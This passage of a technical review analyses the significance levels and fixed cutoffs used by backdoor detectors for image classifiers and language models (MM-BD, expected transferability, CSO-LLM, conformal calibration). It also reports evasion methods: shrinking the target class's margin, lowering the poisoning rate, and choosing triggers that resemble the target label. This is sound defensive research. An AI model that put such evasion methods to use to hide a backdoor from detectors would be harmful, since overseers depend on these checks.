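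This detector omits values by class instead of by size. For each class c, it leaves out the K − 1 pairs with c as the target and fits a Gamma curve G_c to the others. Since this choice does not depend on how large the values are, the sample keeps its upper tail and the fit needs no conditioning. The largest omitted value, r_c, gives the p-value

p_c = 1 − G_c(r_c)^(K−1)

The detector then takes the smallest of the K p-values, p_min, and corrects for having chosen it:

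p = 1 − (1 − p_min)^K

Substituting the first formula into the second gives 1 − G_c(r_c)^(K(K−1)) for the most suspicious class. The other detector uses the same formula, so the two detectors' inference differs only in how they fit the null distribution.

At θ = 0.05, the detector found all 18 attacks on CIFAR-10 with each of two network designs, and raised one false alarm in 12 runs on clean data. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would raise at least one false alarm in 12 clean runs about 46% of the time. In 12 more clean runs with two other designs, the detector raised none.

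Xiang and colleagues then varied the required share of moved images from 82% to 98% for two attacks that each had three source classes. One used a chessboard trigger, and its p-value stayed below 10⁻³²³, too small for the computer to represent. The other used a small cross, and its largest p-value over the nine settings was 0.018. The test therefore detects the cross attack at every setting with a level of 0.05 but misses it in at least one with a level of 0.01.

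The miss would be narrow. For ten classes, a p-value of 0.018 corresponds to a tail probability of about 0.0002 for the largest value, while a level of 0.01 requires about 0.00011. On the exponential scale, the value is 8.5 times the mean and the cutoff is 9.1 times the mean. The result also depends on the search setting. At the default share of 95%, the p-value for the cross never exceeded 0.0004 as the search's other main parameter varied, so either level would have caught it. A defender who uses 0.01 has less margin for a poorly chosen setting than one who uses 0.05.

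### False alarms in later tests

Wang and colleagues retested the detector for finished models on newly trained classifiers when they compared it with MM-BD. It flagged 7 of 30 clean models on CIFAR-10, 3 of 30 on CIFAR-100, 10 of 30 on the traffic signs of GTSRB and none of 10 on TinyImageNet. They adjusted the cutoff for best performance, as they did for Neural Cleanse, so the cutoff may not have been 0.05. If it was, the CIFAR-10 result contradicts the nominal rate, because a detector that flags 5% of clean models would flag seven or more of 30 in fewer than one in a thousand such tests.

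Several conditions had changed. The CIFAR-10 models used ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-20. On the other datasets, Wang and colleagues saved time by searching for one change per target class instead of one per pair of classes, and used two images per class. The earlier finding that the test was conservative came from 25 models of one design and did not hold under the new conditions.

The type of trigger affected detection more than any choice of level could. On CIFAR-10, the detector found 93% to 100% of backdoors whose triggers added small amounts to pixel values, the kind it was designed for. It found only 13% to 63% of those whose triggers replaced or blended a patch of the image. The 13% rate, for one patch trigger, was lower than the 23% of clean models it flagged, although a detection counted only if the detector also named the right target class.

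The 0.05 level is still used for language models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, applied an order-statistic test to models that answer with one of a fixed set of labels. For each label, their detector searches for added text that makes the model prefer that label to the correct one, and uses the size of the preference as the statistic. With seven labels, it fits the null distribution to the six smallest values. The test is complicated by words that push a model towards a label even without a backdoor, such as "magnificent", which pushes it towards labelling a review "positive".

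Li and colleagues tested the detector on Qwen3-4B models trained to sort questions into seven topics. The version without a penalty for text that resembles the natural features of a class flagged all ten clean models and correctly identified no backdoored ones. Of two versions with the penalty, one flagged one of the ten clean models and the other flagged two, and both found at least eight of ten backdoored models for every attack. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, one false alarm in ten clean models is unremarkable, and two or more would occur about 9% of the time. The level was 0.05 throughout, so the fall from ten false alarms to one or two came entirely from the change in the statistic.

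## The maximum-margin detector at four significance levels

MM-BD, Wang and colleagues' detector, keeps Xiang and colleagues' order-statistic p-value but needs no images and assumes nothing about the trigger's form. At a significance level of 0.05, it flagged more than 11% of clean ten-class CIFAR-10 models. Lowering the level to 0.005 removed the false alarms but reduced the detection rate by nine percentage points. The way MM-BD estimates its null distribution is enough to explain a gap this large between the nominal and actual false-positive rates.

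### The largest margin for each class

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. A class's margin on an image is its logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. For each class, MM-BD searches for the input with the largest margin, even if that input looks like noise to a person. It starts from 30 images of random pixels, changes them step by step to raise the margin while keeping pixel values within the valid range, and records the largest margin it reaches. A ten-class model therefore gives ten maximum margins.

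Wang and colleagues expect the target class of a backdoor to have by far the largest margin. The natural features of a class vary, since birds come in many species and poses, but the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image. The trigger also has to outweigh the features of the image's true class, so the model learns to respond to it very strongly.

A linear classifier illustrates the effect. Suppose it gives every training image, including the poisoned ones, a margin of at least τ. Let g_s and g_t be the logits of the source and target classes.

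- A clean image x of the source class satisfies g_s(x) − g_t(x) ≥ τ.
- The same image with the trigger v added carries the target label, so g_t(x + v) − g_s(x + v) ≥ τ.
- In a linear model, g(x + v) = g(x) + g(v), so adding the two inequalities gives g_t(v) − g_s(v) ≥ 2τ.

The trigger alone thus favours the target class over the source class by at least 2τ, twice the minimum for an ordinary image. This argument sets no upper limit on the other classes' margins, so a clean class can also have a very large margin.

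Maximising the margin works better than maximising the logit alone. In a clean TinyImageNet model, an image that maximised the logit for "plunger" also had a high logit for "drumstick", so its margin was small. If many classes have a similar class like this, a class without one looks like an outlier and causes a false alarm. Maximising the margin directly gave most classes fairly large margins.

MM-BD fits a Gamma curve H to all the class margins except the largest, r_max. For K classes, the p-value is

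p = 1 − H(r_max)^(K−1)

This p-value would be almost uniform for clean models if H were known, but the detector has to estimate H, and for CIFAR-10 it has only nine numbers to do so. Wang and colleagues nonetheless write that the p-value is uniform. The test of Xiang and colleagues also leaves out its largest values but corrects the fit for their absence, while Wang and colleagues describe no such correction.

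### Results on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues used a significance level of 0.05 in their main experiments and then tried three stricter levels on their CIFAR-10 models. The last column converts the detection rates into counts, based on 30 backdoored models for each of ten attacks.

| θ | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models found | Number found out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.3% | 91.3% | 274 |
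| 0.02 | 11.3% | 88.0% | 264 |
| 0.01 | 6.7% | 85.3% | 256 |
| 0.005 | 0% | 82.3% | 247 |

Lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.02 caught ten fewer backdoored models and removed no false alarms. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 removed the false alarms but caught 27 fewer backdoored models. As with the earlier detectors, a detection counted only if the detector also identified the right target class.

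The false detection rates are less certain than the detection rates because they come from few clean models. In the paper's main comparison, 86.7% of 30 clean CIFAR-10 models passed at 0.05, so four (13.3%) were flagged. The 11.3% figure doesn't fit a set of 30 models, since three flagged models would be 10% and four would be 13.3%. It could be a misprint for 13.3% or come from a larger set, such as 17 flagged out of 150. If the 0% at the strictest level comes from 30 models, it is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%.

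If the true false alarm rate were 5%, four or more false alarms in 30 would occur about 6% of the time, so four are not conclusive evidence against that rate. However, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) later found a rate similar to four in 30 in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*. They ran MM-BD five times, with different random starting points, on each of ten clean CIFAR-10 models, and it raised a false alarm in 14% of the 50 runs. The reviewers of the MM-BD paper also raised concerns about a high false positive rate on datasets with few classes.

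### How 5% can become 16.8%

An example with an exact solution shows how the nominal and actual rates can differ. Suppose that the ten class margins of a clean model are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The detector uses the correct family of distributions but estimates the mean as the average of the nine smallest margins. It then computes the p-value with an exponent of 9, as MM-BD does.

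At θ = 0.05, the calculation has four steps:

1. The detector flags the model if the tail probability of the largest value is below 1 − 0.95^(1/9) = 0.00568. For an exponential curve, this means that the largest value exceeds c = −ln(0.00568) = 5.17 times the estimated mean.
2. If S is the sum of all ten values, the estimated mean is (S − r_max)/9. The largest value therefore exceeds the cutoff when its share of the sum, r_max/S, is above c/(c + 9) = 0.365.
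3. The statistician Ronald Fisher derived the probability that the largest of ten exponential values makes up more than a share x of their sum. It is 10(1 − x)^9 − 45(1 − 2x)^9 + 120(1 − 3x)^9 − …, and the series stops when the term in brackets is no longer positive.
4. For x = 0.365, the first term is 0.1682 and the second is 0.0003, so the probability is about 0.168.

A test that promises 5% false alarms thus flags 16.8% of clean models. The same steps give the other levels:

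| Nominal rate (θ) | Cutoff, as a multiple of the estimated mean | Share of the sum required | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.17 | 0.365 | 16.8% |
| 2% | 6.10 | 0.404 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 6.80 | 0.430 | 6.3% |
| 0.5% | 7.49 | 0.454 | 4.3% |

Stricter significance levels lower the actual false-positive rate but increase its ratio to the nominal rate, from 3.4 at 5% to 8.6 at 0.5%. To flag only 5% of clean models in this example, a user would have to set θ to about 0.0066.

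The measured rates for MM-BD are close to these figures. An actual rate of 16.8% would flag five of 30 clean models on average, compared with four in the main experiment, and a rate of 6.3% would flag about two, which matches the measured 6.7%. At the strictest level, a detector with a true rate of 4.3% would flag none of 30 clean models about 27% of the time, so the measured 0% is weak evidence that a significance level of 0.005 holds the false-positive rate to 0.5%.

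### Three causes of the gap

The exponent K − 1 accounts for only about half a percentage point.

Leaving out the largest value matters most, because the average of the others underestimates the mean. If the true mean is 1, the expected sum of all ten values is 10 and the expected largest value is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93. The other nine therefore average (10 − 2.93)/9 = 0.786. A detector that always used 0.786 as the mean would have a cutoff of 5.17 × 0.786 = 4.06. Each class would have a 1.7% chance of exceeding this cutoff, and the detector would flag 15.9% of clean models.

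The remaining rise, from 15.9% to 16.8%, comes from estimating the mean with only nine values. The estimate varies from model to model, and a model whose estimate happens to be low is easier to flag.

A standard correction for the missing value confirms that its omission is the main cause. The correction replaces the omitted value with the second largest, adds it to the other nine and divides the total by nine, which gives the right mean on average. With c = 5.17 as before, the false detection rate is then the product of 1/(1 + c/9 − 1/k) for k from 2 to 10, or 6.5%.

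This correction also makes backdoors harder to find. In a backdoored model, the omitted value belongs to the backdoor and the other nine are a complete set of ordinary values, so counting the largest of them twice overestimates the mean by about 31%. The cutoff rises from 5.17 to about 6.8 times the true mean, almost exactly where an uncorrected test at θ = 0.01 would put it. The correction therefore separates clean from backdoored models no better than a stricter level does, but it brings the actual false detection rate closer to the stated level.

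All three causes weaken as the number of classes grows. With 100 classes, the 99 smallest values average 0.958 instead of 0.786, and a nominal 5% false-alarm rate becomes about 6.7%. Wang and colleagues flagged none of 30 clean models on CIFAR-100, which would happen about one time in eight at that rate. With seven classes, the nominal 5% becomes 21%. Li and colleagues used the same exponent for their seven-label language models, so the two false alarms in ten from one version of their detector are close to the expected rate.

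The example is only an illustration, because MM-BD fits a Gamma curve, which has two parameters and can look exponential or almost normal. If the margins followed a normal curve and the detector estimated its mean and standard deviation from the other nine values, a nominal 5% false-positive rate would become about 22%. Real margins need not follow any of these curves, and they are not independent.

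### The same levels on spiking networks

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, tested the same four levels on spiking networks, which pass on discrete pulses instead of continuous values. Their networks classified recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness. Their detector computes margins from the average internal charge of the output neurons, because pulse counts contained too little information about the backdoor. It fits a Gamma curve to all margins except the largest and uses the exponent K instead of K − 1.

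Each cell of the table gives the share of clean models flagged, followed by the share of backdoored models found. Each dataset had ten clean models.

| θ | DVS128-Gesture (11 classes) | CIFAR10-DVS (10 classes) | N-Caltech101 (101 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% / 100% | 20% / 100% | 10% / 95% |
| 0.02 | 20% / 95% | 10% / 100% | 10% / 95% |
| 0.01 | 10% / 90% | 10% / 100% | 10% / 90% |
| 0.005 | 10% / 85% | 10% / 95% | 0% / 90% |

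The exponent K removes only the smallest of the three causes. In the exponential example with ten classes, it lowers the actual false-alarm rate at θ = 0.05 only from 16.8% to 15.7%. The false alarms on two of ten CIFAR10-DVS models fit that rate well. For DVS128-Gesture, the paper's main results show one false alarm at 0.05 instead of two, so a single model accounts for the difference of ten percentage points.

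The paper recommends lowering the level to 0.02 for CIFAR10-DVS because this halved the false alarms without reducing detection. That reduction came from one clean model whose p-value lay between 0.02 and 0.05, and the paper used the same ten models to choose the level and to evaluate it. One false alarm in ten is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39%.

### False alarms that a stricter level does not remove

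A more accurate null distribution would not prevent every false alarm, because some clean models have one class with an unusually large margin. Yang and colleagues attribute many false alarms to classes with strong or unique features. In their experiments, MM-BD raised a false alarm in 24% of runs on clean traffic-sign models with 43 classes and in 22% on TinyImageNet models with 40 classes. The exponential example predicts only 8% to 9% for that many classes.

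Each of these rates is rough because it comes from ten models. The random starting points of the search also affect the results. If all five runs on each model had agreed, the number of false alarms on each dataset would be a multiple of five. The counts on the three datasets were 7, 12 and 11, so on each of them at least one clean model passed in some runs and failed in others.

Yang and colleagues changed the detector's statistic but kept the same test. Their version penalises inputs that activate a class's natural features, which it learns from ten clean images per class. False alarms fell from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10, from 24% to 14% on traffic signs and from 22% to 12% on TinyImageNet. Detection also improved against most attacks, which a stricter significance level cannot achieve.

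Class imbalance is another cause of large margins in clean models. A model can become overconfident about a class that has many more training images than the others. Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training models with 1,000 images for each class except "truck", which had more. Severe imbalance triggered the detector, but moderate imbalance did not. They suspect that imbalance also explains their false alarms on the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, where the detector flagged 3 of 30 clean models even though 43 classes should give a better fit than CIFAR-10's ten. Li, Liu and colleagues found no such effect in spiking networks, but they considered it impractical to give one class more than twice as many examples as the others.

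Wang and colleagues also trained a backdoored model on 4,000 images per class, including poisoned images, to rule out class imbalance as the reason for successful detections. The model's p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the backdoor alone produced an extreme margin.

A clean model can have an even smaller p-value. Wang and colleagues trained one on clean data with an extra term that rewarded a large maximum margin for the class "truck". It classified 91.42% of test images correctly, about as many as an ordinary model, and its p-value was 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹. The detector flags this model at all four levels, and would still flag it at a level a million times stricter than 0.005. Wang and colleagues argue that no honest developer would train a model this way, but the experiment shows that a tiny p-value is evidence of an unusual margin, which can have causes other than a backdoor.

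Some kinds of data produce such margins without any special training. On classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, MM-BD flagged 2 of 10 clean models and only 7 of 10 backdoored ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that clean point-cloud models have natural patterns that work like a trigger on most inputs. MM-BD made no mistakes on 10 clean and 10 backdoored models that recognise spoken commands.

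### Backdoors that a more lenient level does not catch

An attacker who controls training can also shrink the margin of the target class. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored model to reduce this margin while enlarging those of the other classes. The trigger still worked on 96% of images, and the p-value was 0.34, so the detector would miss the backdoor even at a very lenient significance level of 0.2. The attack was slow, with one pass through the training data taking 642 minutes, compared with 35 minutes for all of normal training. It also lowered accuracy on clean images to 88.75%.

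Poisoning fewer images is an easier way to evade detection. Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked reliably. For CIFAR-10 attacks with one source class, MM-BD detected 66% of backdoors that used a small patch and 32% of those that used a faint chessboard pattern. They then added the trigger to some images of other classes without changing their labels, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger outside the source class. Detection fell to 40% for the patch and to zero for the chessboard. The detection rates of 82% to 91% in the four-level experiment therefore apply to more heavily poisoned models, and a defender cannot know in advance how heavily a model was poisoned.

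### The 0.08 rule in the Rayan contest

*No Trust Issues Here* (December 2025) describes a Rayan AI Contest entry based on MM-BD, which correctly classified about 60% of the contest's models as clean or backdoored. The entry replaced the search over random pixels with a search over the network's activations after its first block, starting from real images. The detector still scores each class by the highest confidence the search reaches. It fits the exponential curve to all but the largest score, then applies the 0.08 cutoff to the largest score's p-value. The entry reached 78% accuracy and came second, one percentage point behind the winner.

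The entrants chose the exponential curve because it gave the best separation, but the report does not say whether they chose 0.08 for the same reason, and it gives no other reason. It also describes no correction, such as the exponent in MM-BD, for taking the largest of several scores.

Without a correction, the rule flags models much more readily than MM-BD at a level of 0.08. For an exponential curve that starts at zero, a p-value below 0.08 means the largest score is more than −ln(0.08) = 2.53 times the average of the others. If the scores of a clean ten-class model followed an exponential distribution, Fisher's formula would give a false detection rate of 84%. Including the exponent 9 in the p-value would lower this to 23%.

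A false detection rate of 84% is inconsistent with the contest result. If half of the test models were clean, a detector with that rate could be at most 58% accurate, even if it found every backdoor. So if the p-value has no correction, the scores of clean models must lie much closer together than an exponential curve implies, so that the largest is rarely 2.53 times the average of the rest. The poor fit of the curve then offsets the missing correction, and 0.08 works as a cutoff on the ratio between the largest score and the average of the others.

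The accuracy figure does not determine how many clean models this cutoff flags. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, 78% accuracy could mean that the cutoff flags no clean models and misses 44% of backdoored ones, or that it flags 44% of clean models and misses no backdoored ones. Anyone applying the rule to other models would first have to measure its false detection rate on clean models.

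## Fixed cutoffs for models with too few classes

Many classifiers have only two classes, such as positive and negative reviews or healthy and diseased patients. An order-statistic test cannot estimate a null distribution from so few values, so detectors for these models compare the statistic with a constant. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) derived a cutoff of 1/2 for image classifiers. CSO-LLM, the 2026 detector for language models, uses 0.9 when a model has fewer than five possible answers.

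### One value to fit

When a model has only two classes, a test like MM-BD sets aside the larger class statistic and fits a Gamma curve to the other. The best fit to a single value is a spike at that value, which gives the larger statistic a p-value of zero. The test therefore flags every such model.

An exponential curve has only one parameter and does not collapse in this way, but it still gives a useless result. Suppose that the two statistics of a clean model are independent and follow the same exponential distribution. The fitted mean is the smaller value, and a test at 0.05 flags the model if the larger value is more than −ln(0.05) = 3.0 times the smaller. The chance that the larger value is more than c times the smaller is 2/(1 + c), so the test flags 50% of clean models. Keeping false alarms to 5% would require a ratio of 39.

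Adding classes lowers the false detection rate only gradually. The same calculation gives a rate of 37% for three classes, 30% for four and 26% for five.

Setting aside one class also assumes that the attack has only one target. In a two-class model, an attacker can plant a backdoor targeting each class, which makes the remaining value suspicious too.

### Expected transferability

Xiang and colleagues avoid comparing classes. Their statistic, expected transferability (ET), compares images within one class:

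1. Take an image x and find the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it.
2. Apply the same change to another image y of the same class.
3. If the model misclassifies y as well, the change transfers from x to y.

The ET of a class is the probability that a change transfers between two randomly chosen images of that class. A high value suggests a backdoor whose target is the other class, because a trigger works on almost any image. A search rarely finds the exact smallest change, so the formal definition accepts any change whose size is within a small ε of the minimum.

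The cutoff of 1/2 comes from comparing sizes. Suppose that x needs a change of at least size 1 and y needs one of at least size 2. The change for x is too small to work on y, but the change for y may work on x. At most one of the two changes works on the other input, so ET is at most 1/2 when the changes are exact minimums.

For approximate changes, let M be the probability that the changes for two random images transfer in both directions, and N the probability that they transfer in neither. At least one direction succeeds with probability 1 − N. The probabilities of the two directions are equal, and their sum is (1 − N) + M, so

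ET = 1/2 + (M − N)/2

ET therefore exceeds 1/2 exactly when two-way transfer is more common than no transfer. In a clean model, M approaches zero as ε shrinks, and N should be above 1/2 because different images usually need different changes. In a backdoored model, the changes found for different images should all resemble the trigger and transfer both ways, so M should be close to 1.

ET is a share of image pairs, so its scale does not depend on the dataset. Patch sizes, by contrast, are larger for images of 96 × 96 pixels than for images of 32 × 32. Xiang and colleagues plotted ET and three older statistics for two-class models from six image datasets. All four statistics generally separated target classes from other classes within a dataset, but only ET had a range of cutoffs that worked for all six datasets.

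### What the cutoff of 1/2 assumes

The claim that N is above 1/2 in clean models is based on observations of typical classifiers and has not been proved. To check it, Xiang and colleagues took 50 pairs of images for each of six clean classifiers. For most pairs, the smallest change that worked on both images was larger than the smallest change that worked on either image alone.

The argument also holds only if ε is neither too large nor too small. The comparison of sizes applies to backdoored models too, so if the search always found the exact minimum, ET would never exceed 1/2, even with a backdoor. The theorem that guarantees an ET of 1 for a backdoored model requires the trigger to be no larger than ε. In practice the search slightly overshoots the minimum, and the detector repeats it from random starting points and counts a transfer if any of the resulting changes works. Even if the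 cutoff doesn't depend on the dataset, it depends on how precisely the search works.

Xiang and colleagues prove that a clean model's ET never exceeds 1/2 when the model is a simplified classifier whose two classes lie in perpendicular subspaces. Some clean models in this example reach 1/2, so the theory leaves no margin between clean models and the cutoff.

### Detection rates and false alarms at 1/2

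The main experiment used 145 pairs of classes: all 45 pairs from CIFAR-10 and 20 from each of five other datasets. Some pairs combined several original classes into two large ones. Each pair had one clean model and one or two backdoored ones, and the detector had 20 clean images per class. One version of the detector searched for small additions to pixel values, and the other searched for patches that replace part of the image. Each version was tested on the type of trigger it was designed for. The last column of the table gives one-sided 95% bounds.

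| Search | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged | Upper bound on false detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added pixel values | 136 of 145 (94%) | 0 of 145 | 2.0% |
| Patch | 103 of 105 (98%) | 14 of 145 (9.7%) | 15% |

A detection counted only if the detector identified every target class, so the share of backdoored models it flagged may be higher. A user who does not know the trigger type would run both searches and get 14 false alarms on these clean models.

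The same constant gave very different false detection rates for the two searches, and neither rate could be predicted from how the constant was derived. Xiang and colleagues suspect that false detections occur because some classes have a distinctive feature that fits into a small patch and transfers between images like a trigger. They attribute the missed backdoors mainly to searches that failed to recover the trigger.

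The patch search flagged none of 20 clean models from STL-10 but 4 of 20 from TinyImageNet. Differences this large between datasets could be due to chance. The bounds are also somewhat optimistic, because the 45 CIFAR-10 models share ten classes and are not independent samples.

Fewer images make the estimate coarser. With two images per class, the estimated ET can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. The detector still detected about 80% of the CIFAR-10 models with added-pixel triggers and flagged fewer than 10% of the clean ones.

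The method extends to more classes by treating all classes except the suspected target as one. On ten sets of five CIFAR-10 classes, Xiang and colleagues compared it with the order-statistic test at 0.05 and with a version of that test that used Neural Cleanse's cutoff of 2:

| Rule | One backdoor: found | Two backdoors: found | Clean: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET above 1/2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
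| p-value below 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Anomaly index above 2 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The order-statistic test detected every model with one backdoor but none with two, because the second backdoor contaminated the values used for the null distribution. A fixed cutoff does not have this problem.

### The constant in CSO-LLM

CSO-LLM measures how strongly added text can push a language model towards a wrong answer. Its measure, the margin, is the probability of the wrong answer minus that of the correct one, averaged over clean prompts, so it cannot exceed 1.

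If a model has K ≥ K_min = 5 classes, the detector flags it when its order-statistic p-value is below 0.05. With fewer classes, the detector flags it when its largest margin exceeds a constant τ. The designers give 5 as an example of a sufficient number, but they tested only models with two and seven classes, so their experiments do not show at what number of classes the detector should switch tests.

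A fixed cutoff on the plain margin would not work, because clean and backdoored models can have nearly the same margin. In one clean model for film reviews, the words "infectious thoroughly incontournable" gave a margin of 0.9967 towards "positive". In a backdoored model, the best three words reached 0.9990, and the actual trigger, "Tell me seriously", reached only 0.9883.

CSO-LLM therefore needs its penalty on natural features. Yang and colleagues explain why with a linear model, in which a class's score is the product of the input and a weight vector, and a clean class's weight vector is a weighted sum of its training examples. If the search may use only inputs perpendicular to all those examples, the highest score it can reach for a clean class is zero. A target class's weight vector also includes a poisoned example, part of which is perpendicular to the other examples, so the search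 can still reach a score above zero. In this idealised case, any sufficiently small positive cutoff separates target classes from clean ones. CSO-LLM only approximates this case, because it penalises natural features instead of strictly banning them and uses only a small sample of clean prompts.

The experiments on two-answer models used a single cutoff, τ = 0.9. If the two probabilities add up to 1, exceeding it means the added text raises the wrong answer's average probability above 95%. The table gives the results on film reviews for a search over actual words and for a faster search over the numerical vectors that represent words. As with ET, a detection counted only if the target was right.

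| Language model | Word search: clean flagged | Word search: backdoored found | Vector search: clean flagged | Vector search: backdoored found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 71 of 80 |
| Flan-T5-large | 2 of 10 | 70 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 65 of 80 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 of 10 | 75 of 80 | 1 of 10 | 71 of 80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 of 10 | 37 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| Total | 3 of 40 | 259 of 280 | 4 of 40 | 239 of 280 |

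Without the penalty, the word search flagged 36 of the 40 clean models. A cutoff of 0.9 is therefore meaningful only for a particular statistic computed with a particular penalty weight.

An attacker can exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target answer. Neither search detected the backdoor in any of ten models with the trigger "fabulous magnificent" and the target "positive". However, this backdoor is less selective, since other positive words also worked as triggers, with a median success rate of 42%.

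### A stated error rate and an unstated one

A p-value cutoff of 0.05 should flag 5% of clean models, but tests on clean models can show that the actual rate is different. In CSO-LLM's tests on seven-topic models, the word search flagged 2 of 40 clean models, exactly 5%, but the vector search flagged 6. If the vector search's true rate were 5%, six or more false alarms would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so its true rate is probably higher.

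A constant cutoff has no guaranteed false alarm rate, so the user can learn the rate only by running the detector on clean models. The word search gave 3 false alarms in 40, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 18%. Overall, the constant produced 7 false alarms in 80 tests and the p-value rule 8, so neither was clearly better in practice. But a user who wants fewer false alarms can lower θ toward a stated target, while the definition of τ gives no way to predict how many false alarms raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 would remove.

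### What a wide range of working values shows

According to the CSO-LLM paper, many values of τ would work. The paper supports this with a plot of ten clean and ten backdoored Qwen3-0.6B models, in which the two groups' margins do not overlap. Any τ in the gap between them flags all ten backdoored models and no clean ones. If the gap is wide, the result for these 20 models does not depend on a lucky choice of τ, and small shifts in the margins would not change which ones are flagged.

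At τ = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, the word search still flagged 1 of 10 clean Qwen3-0.6B models and missed 5 of 80 backdoored ones. Either 0.9 lay outside the gap or the plotted models did not represent all the attacks.

A gap is also easy to find after seeing the results. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a forerunner of CSO-LLM, tested five clean and five backdoored Flan-T5-small models. It plotted two statistics for each possible target and marked a region that contained all five true backdoor targets and none of the 15 others. The paper did not fix a cutoff beforehand, so the plot shows that the statistics separate these models but does not measure a rule's error rate.

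A fixed cutoff works for a new model family only if the family's clean and backdoored scores fall on the same sides of it as before. A wide gap between the scores in one family cannot establish this, because both groups could shift together in another family, leaving the gap just as wide but in a different place. ET has better support because its common range covered six datasets and several network designs. The evidence for a range in CSO-LLM comes from one language model and one task.

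Yang and colleagues found that a fixed cutoff can transfer badly. They tested BTI-DBF, a detector for image models that labelled every model as backdoored, and added a cutoff to reduce its false alarms. With the stricter of the two cutoffs they tried, 1.0, the detector still flagged clean models in 60% of runs on CIFAR-10, 100% on traffic signs and 18% on TinyImageNet.

CSO-LLM adapts to a new model by adjusting its penalty rather than τ. The user trains ten copies of the model further on clean data and plants a known backdoor in ten others, then picks the penalty weight that detects the most known backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the "clean" copies. If the original model has a backdoor, however, the "clean" copies may inherit it. The procedure would then count correct detections as false alarms and could select a weight that leaves the original backdoor undetected.

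## Calibrating the cutoff on clean models trained for the purpose

A user can set a detector's cutoff with clean models, as well as measure its false detection rate on them. Conformal calibration ranks the suspect model's score among the scores of N clean models, so it needs no assumption about the shape of the null distribution. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) applies this method to image classifiers, training up to 100 small clean models for each screen. Its detector can also discard the highest clean scores. At a significance level of 0.05, discarding 20 of 100 raises the average false detection rate that the paper's theorem allows from 5.9% to 24.8%.

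### Ranking the suspect among clean models

Suppose a defender scores N clean models and then a suspect that is also clean. If all N + 1 models come from the same training process, their scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Barring ties, each model is equally likely to have the highest score, so the suspect outscores the other N with probability 1/(N + 1). By the same argument, the suspect is among the top k with probability k/(N + 1).

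The standard conformal p-value follows from this ranking:

p = (1 + number of clean models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (N + 1)

If the suspect is clean, this p-value is equally likely to be 1/(N + 1), 2/(N + 1) and so on up to 1 (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021, *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*). With 100 clean models and α = 0.05, the test flags the suspect if at most four of them score at least as high as it does, which happens for 5/101, or 4.95%, of clean suspects. With fewer than 19 clean models, the smallest possible p-value is above 0.05, so the test never flags anything.

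The comparison needs no correction for the number of classes. If a model's score is the largest of many class statistics, so is the score of every clean model in the ranking. The method also doesn't require fitting a distribution to the tail of the clean scores. However, with N clean models the smallest possible p-value is of order 1/N, so very strict significance levels require very many clean models. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) notes this limitation for similar tests of whether language models have memorised a text.

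Exchangeability is a strong assumption, because a clean suspect model may have been trained differently from the calibration models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, two clean language models exceeded a cutoff set on other clean models only because they were trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate.

### Luck in the calibration set

The 4.95% is an average over all the sets of 100 clean models that a defender might have trained. A defender has only one set, and its scores may happen to be low. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the false detection rate across these sets as Beta(ℓ, N + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is α(N + 1) rounded down. For N = 100 and α = 0.05, this is Beta(5, 96). Its mean is 4.95%, but one defender in twenty would have an actual rate above 8.9%.

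This error does not average out when a defender reuses the same calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that p-values from one calibration set depend on each other, so an unlucky set produces too many false alarms on every batch of suspect models. Bates and colleagues correct for this by raising the p-values enough to make them valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% share, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

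### The local dominant probability

CBD's score, the local dominant probability, measures how strongly a model favours one class when its inputs are noisy:

1. Take one image from each class that the model classifies correctly.
2. Add random noise to each image 1,024 times and record the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to each class.
3. Average these shares over the images and take the largest average.

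If noise never changes the model's answer, each of K classes gets an equal share and the score is 1/K, the lowest possible value. A backdoor can raise the score. If a trigger still works under noise, the model outputs the target class throughout a large region around each triggered image. If the trigger is also small, the clean image lies close to that region, and noise often moves it inside.

A four-class model without a backdoor scores about 0.25 when there is little noise. If a backdoor makes the model assign 60% of the noisy copies of the three other images to the target class, along with all copies of the target class's own image, the score is (3 × 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.70.

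The right amount of noise depends on the dataset. With too little, every model scores about 1/K, and with too much, clean models may also be biased towards a single class. Xiang, Xiong and Li increase the noise until the clean calibration models classify less than 10% of noisy images correctly on average. This uses the calibration models to set the score, which the conformal argument strictly doesn't allow, but any one of 100 models has little effect on the average.

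### Shadow models and discarded scores

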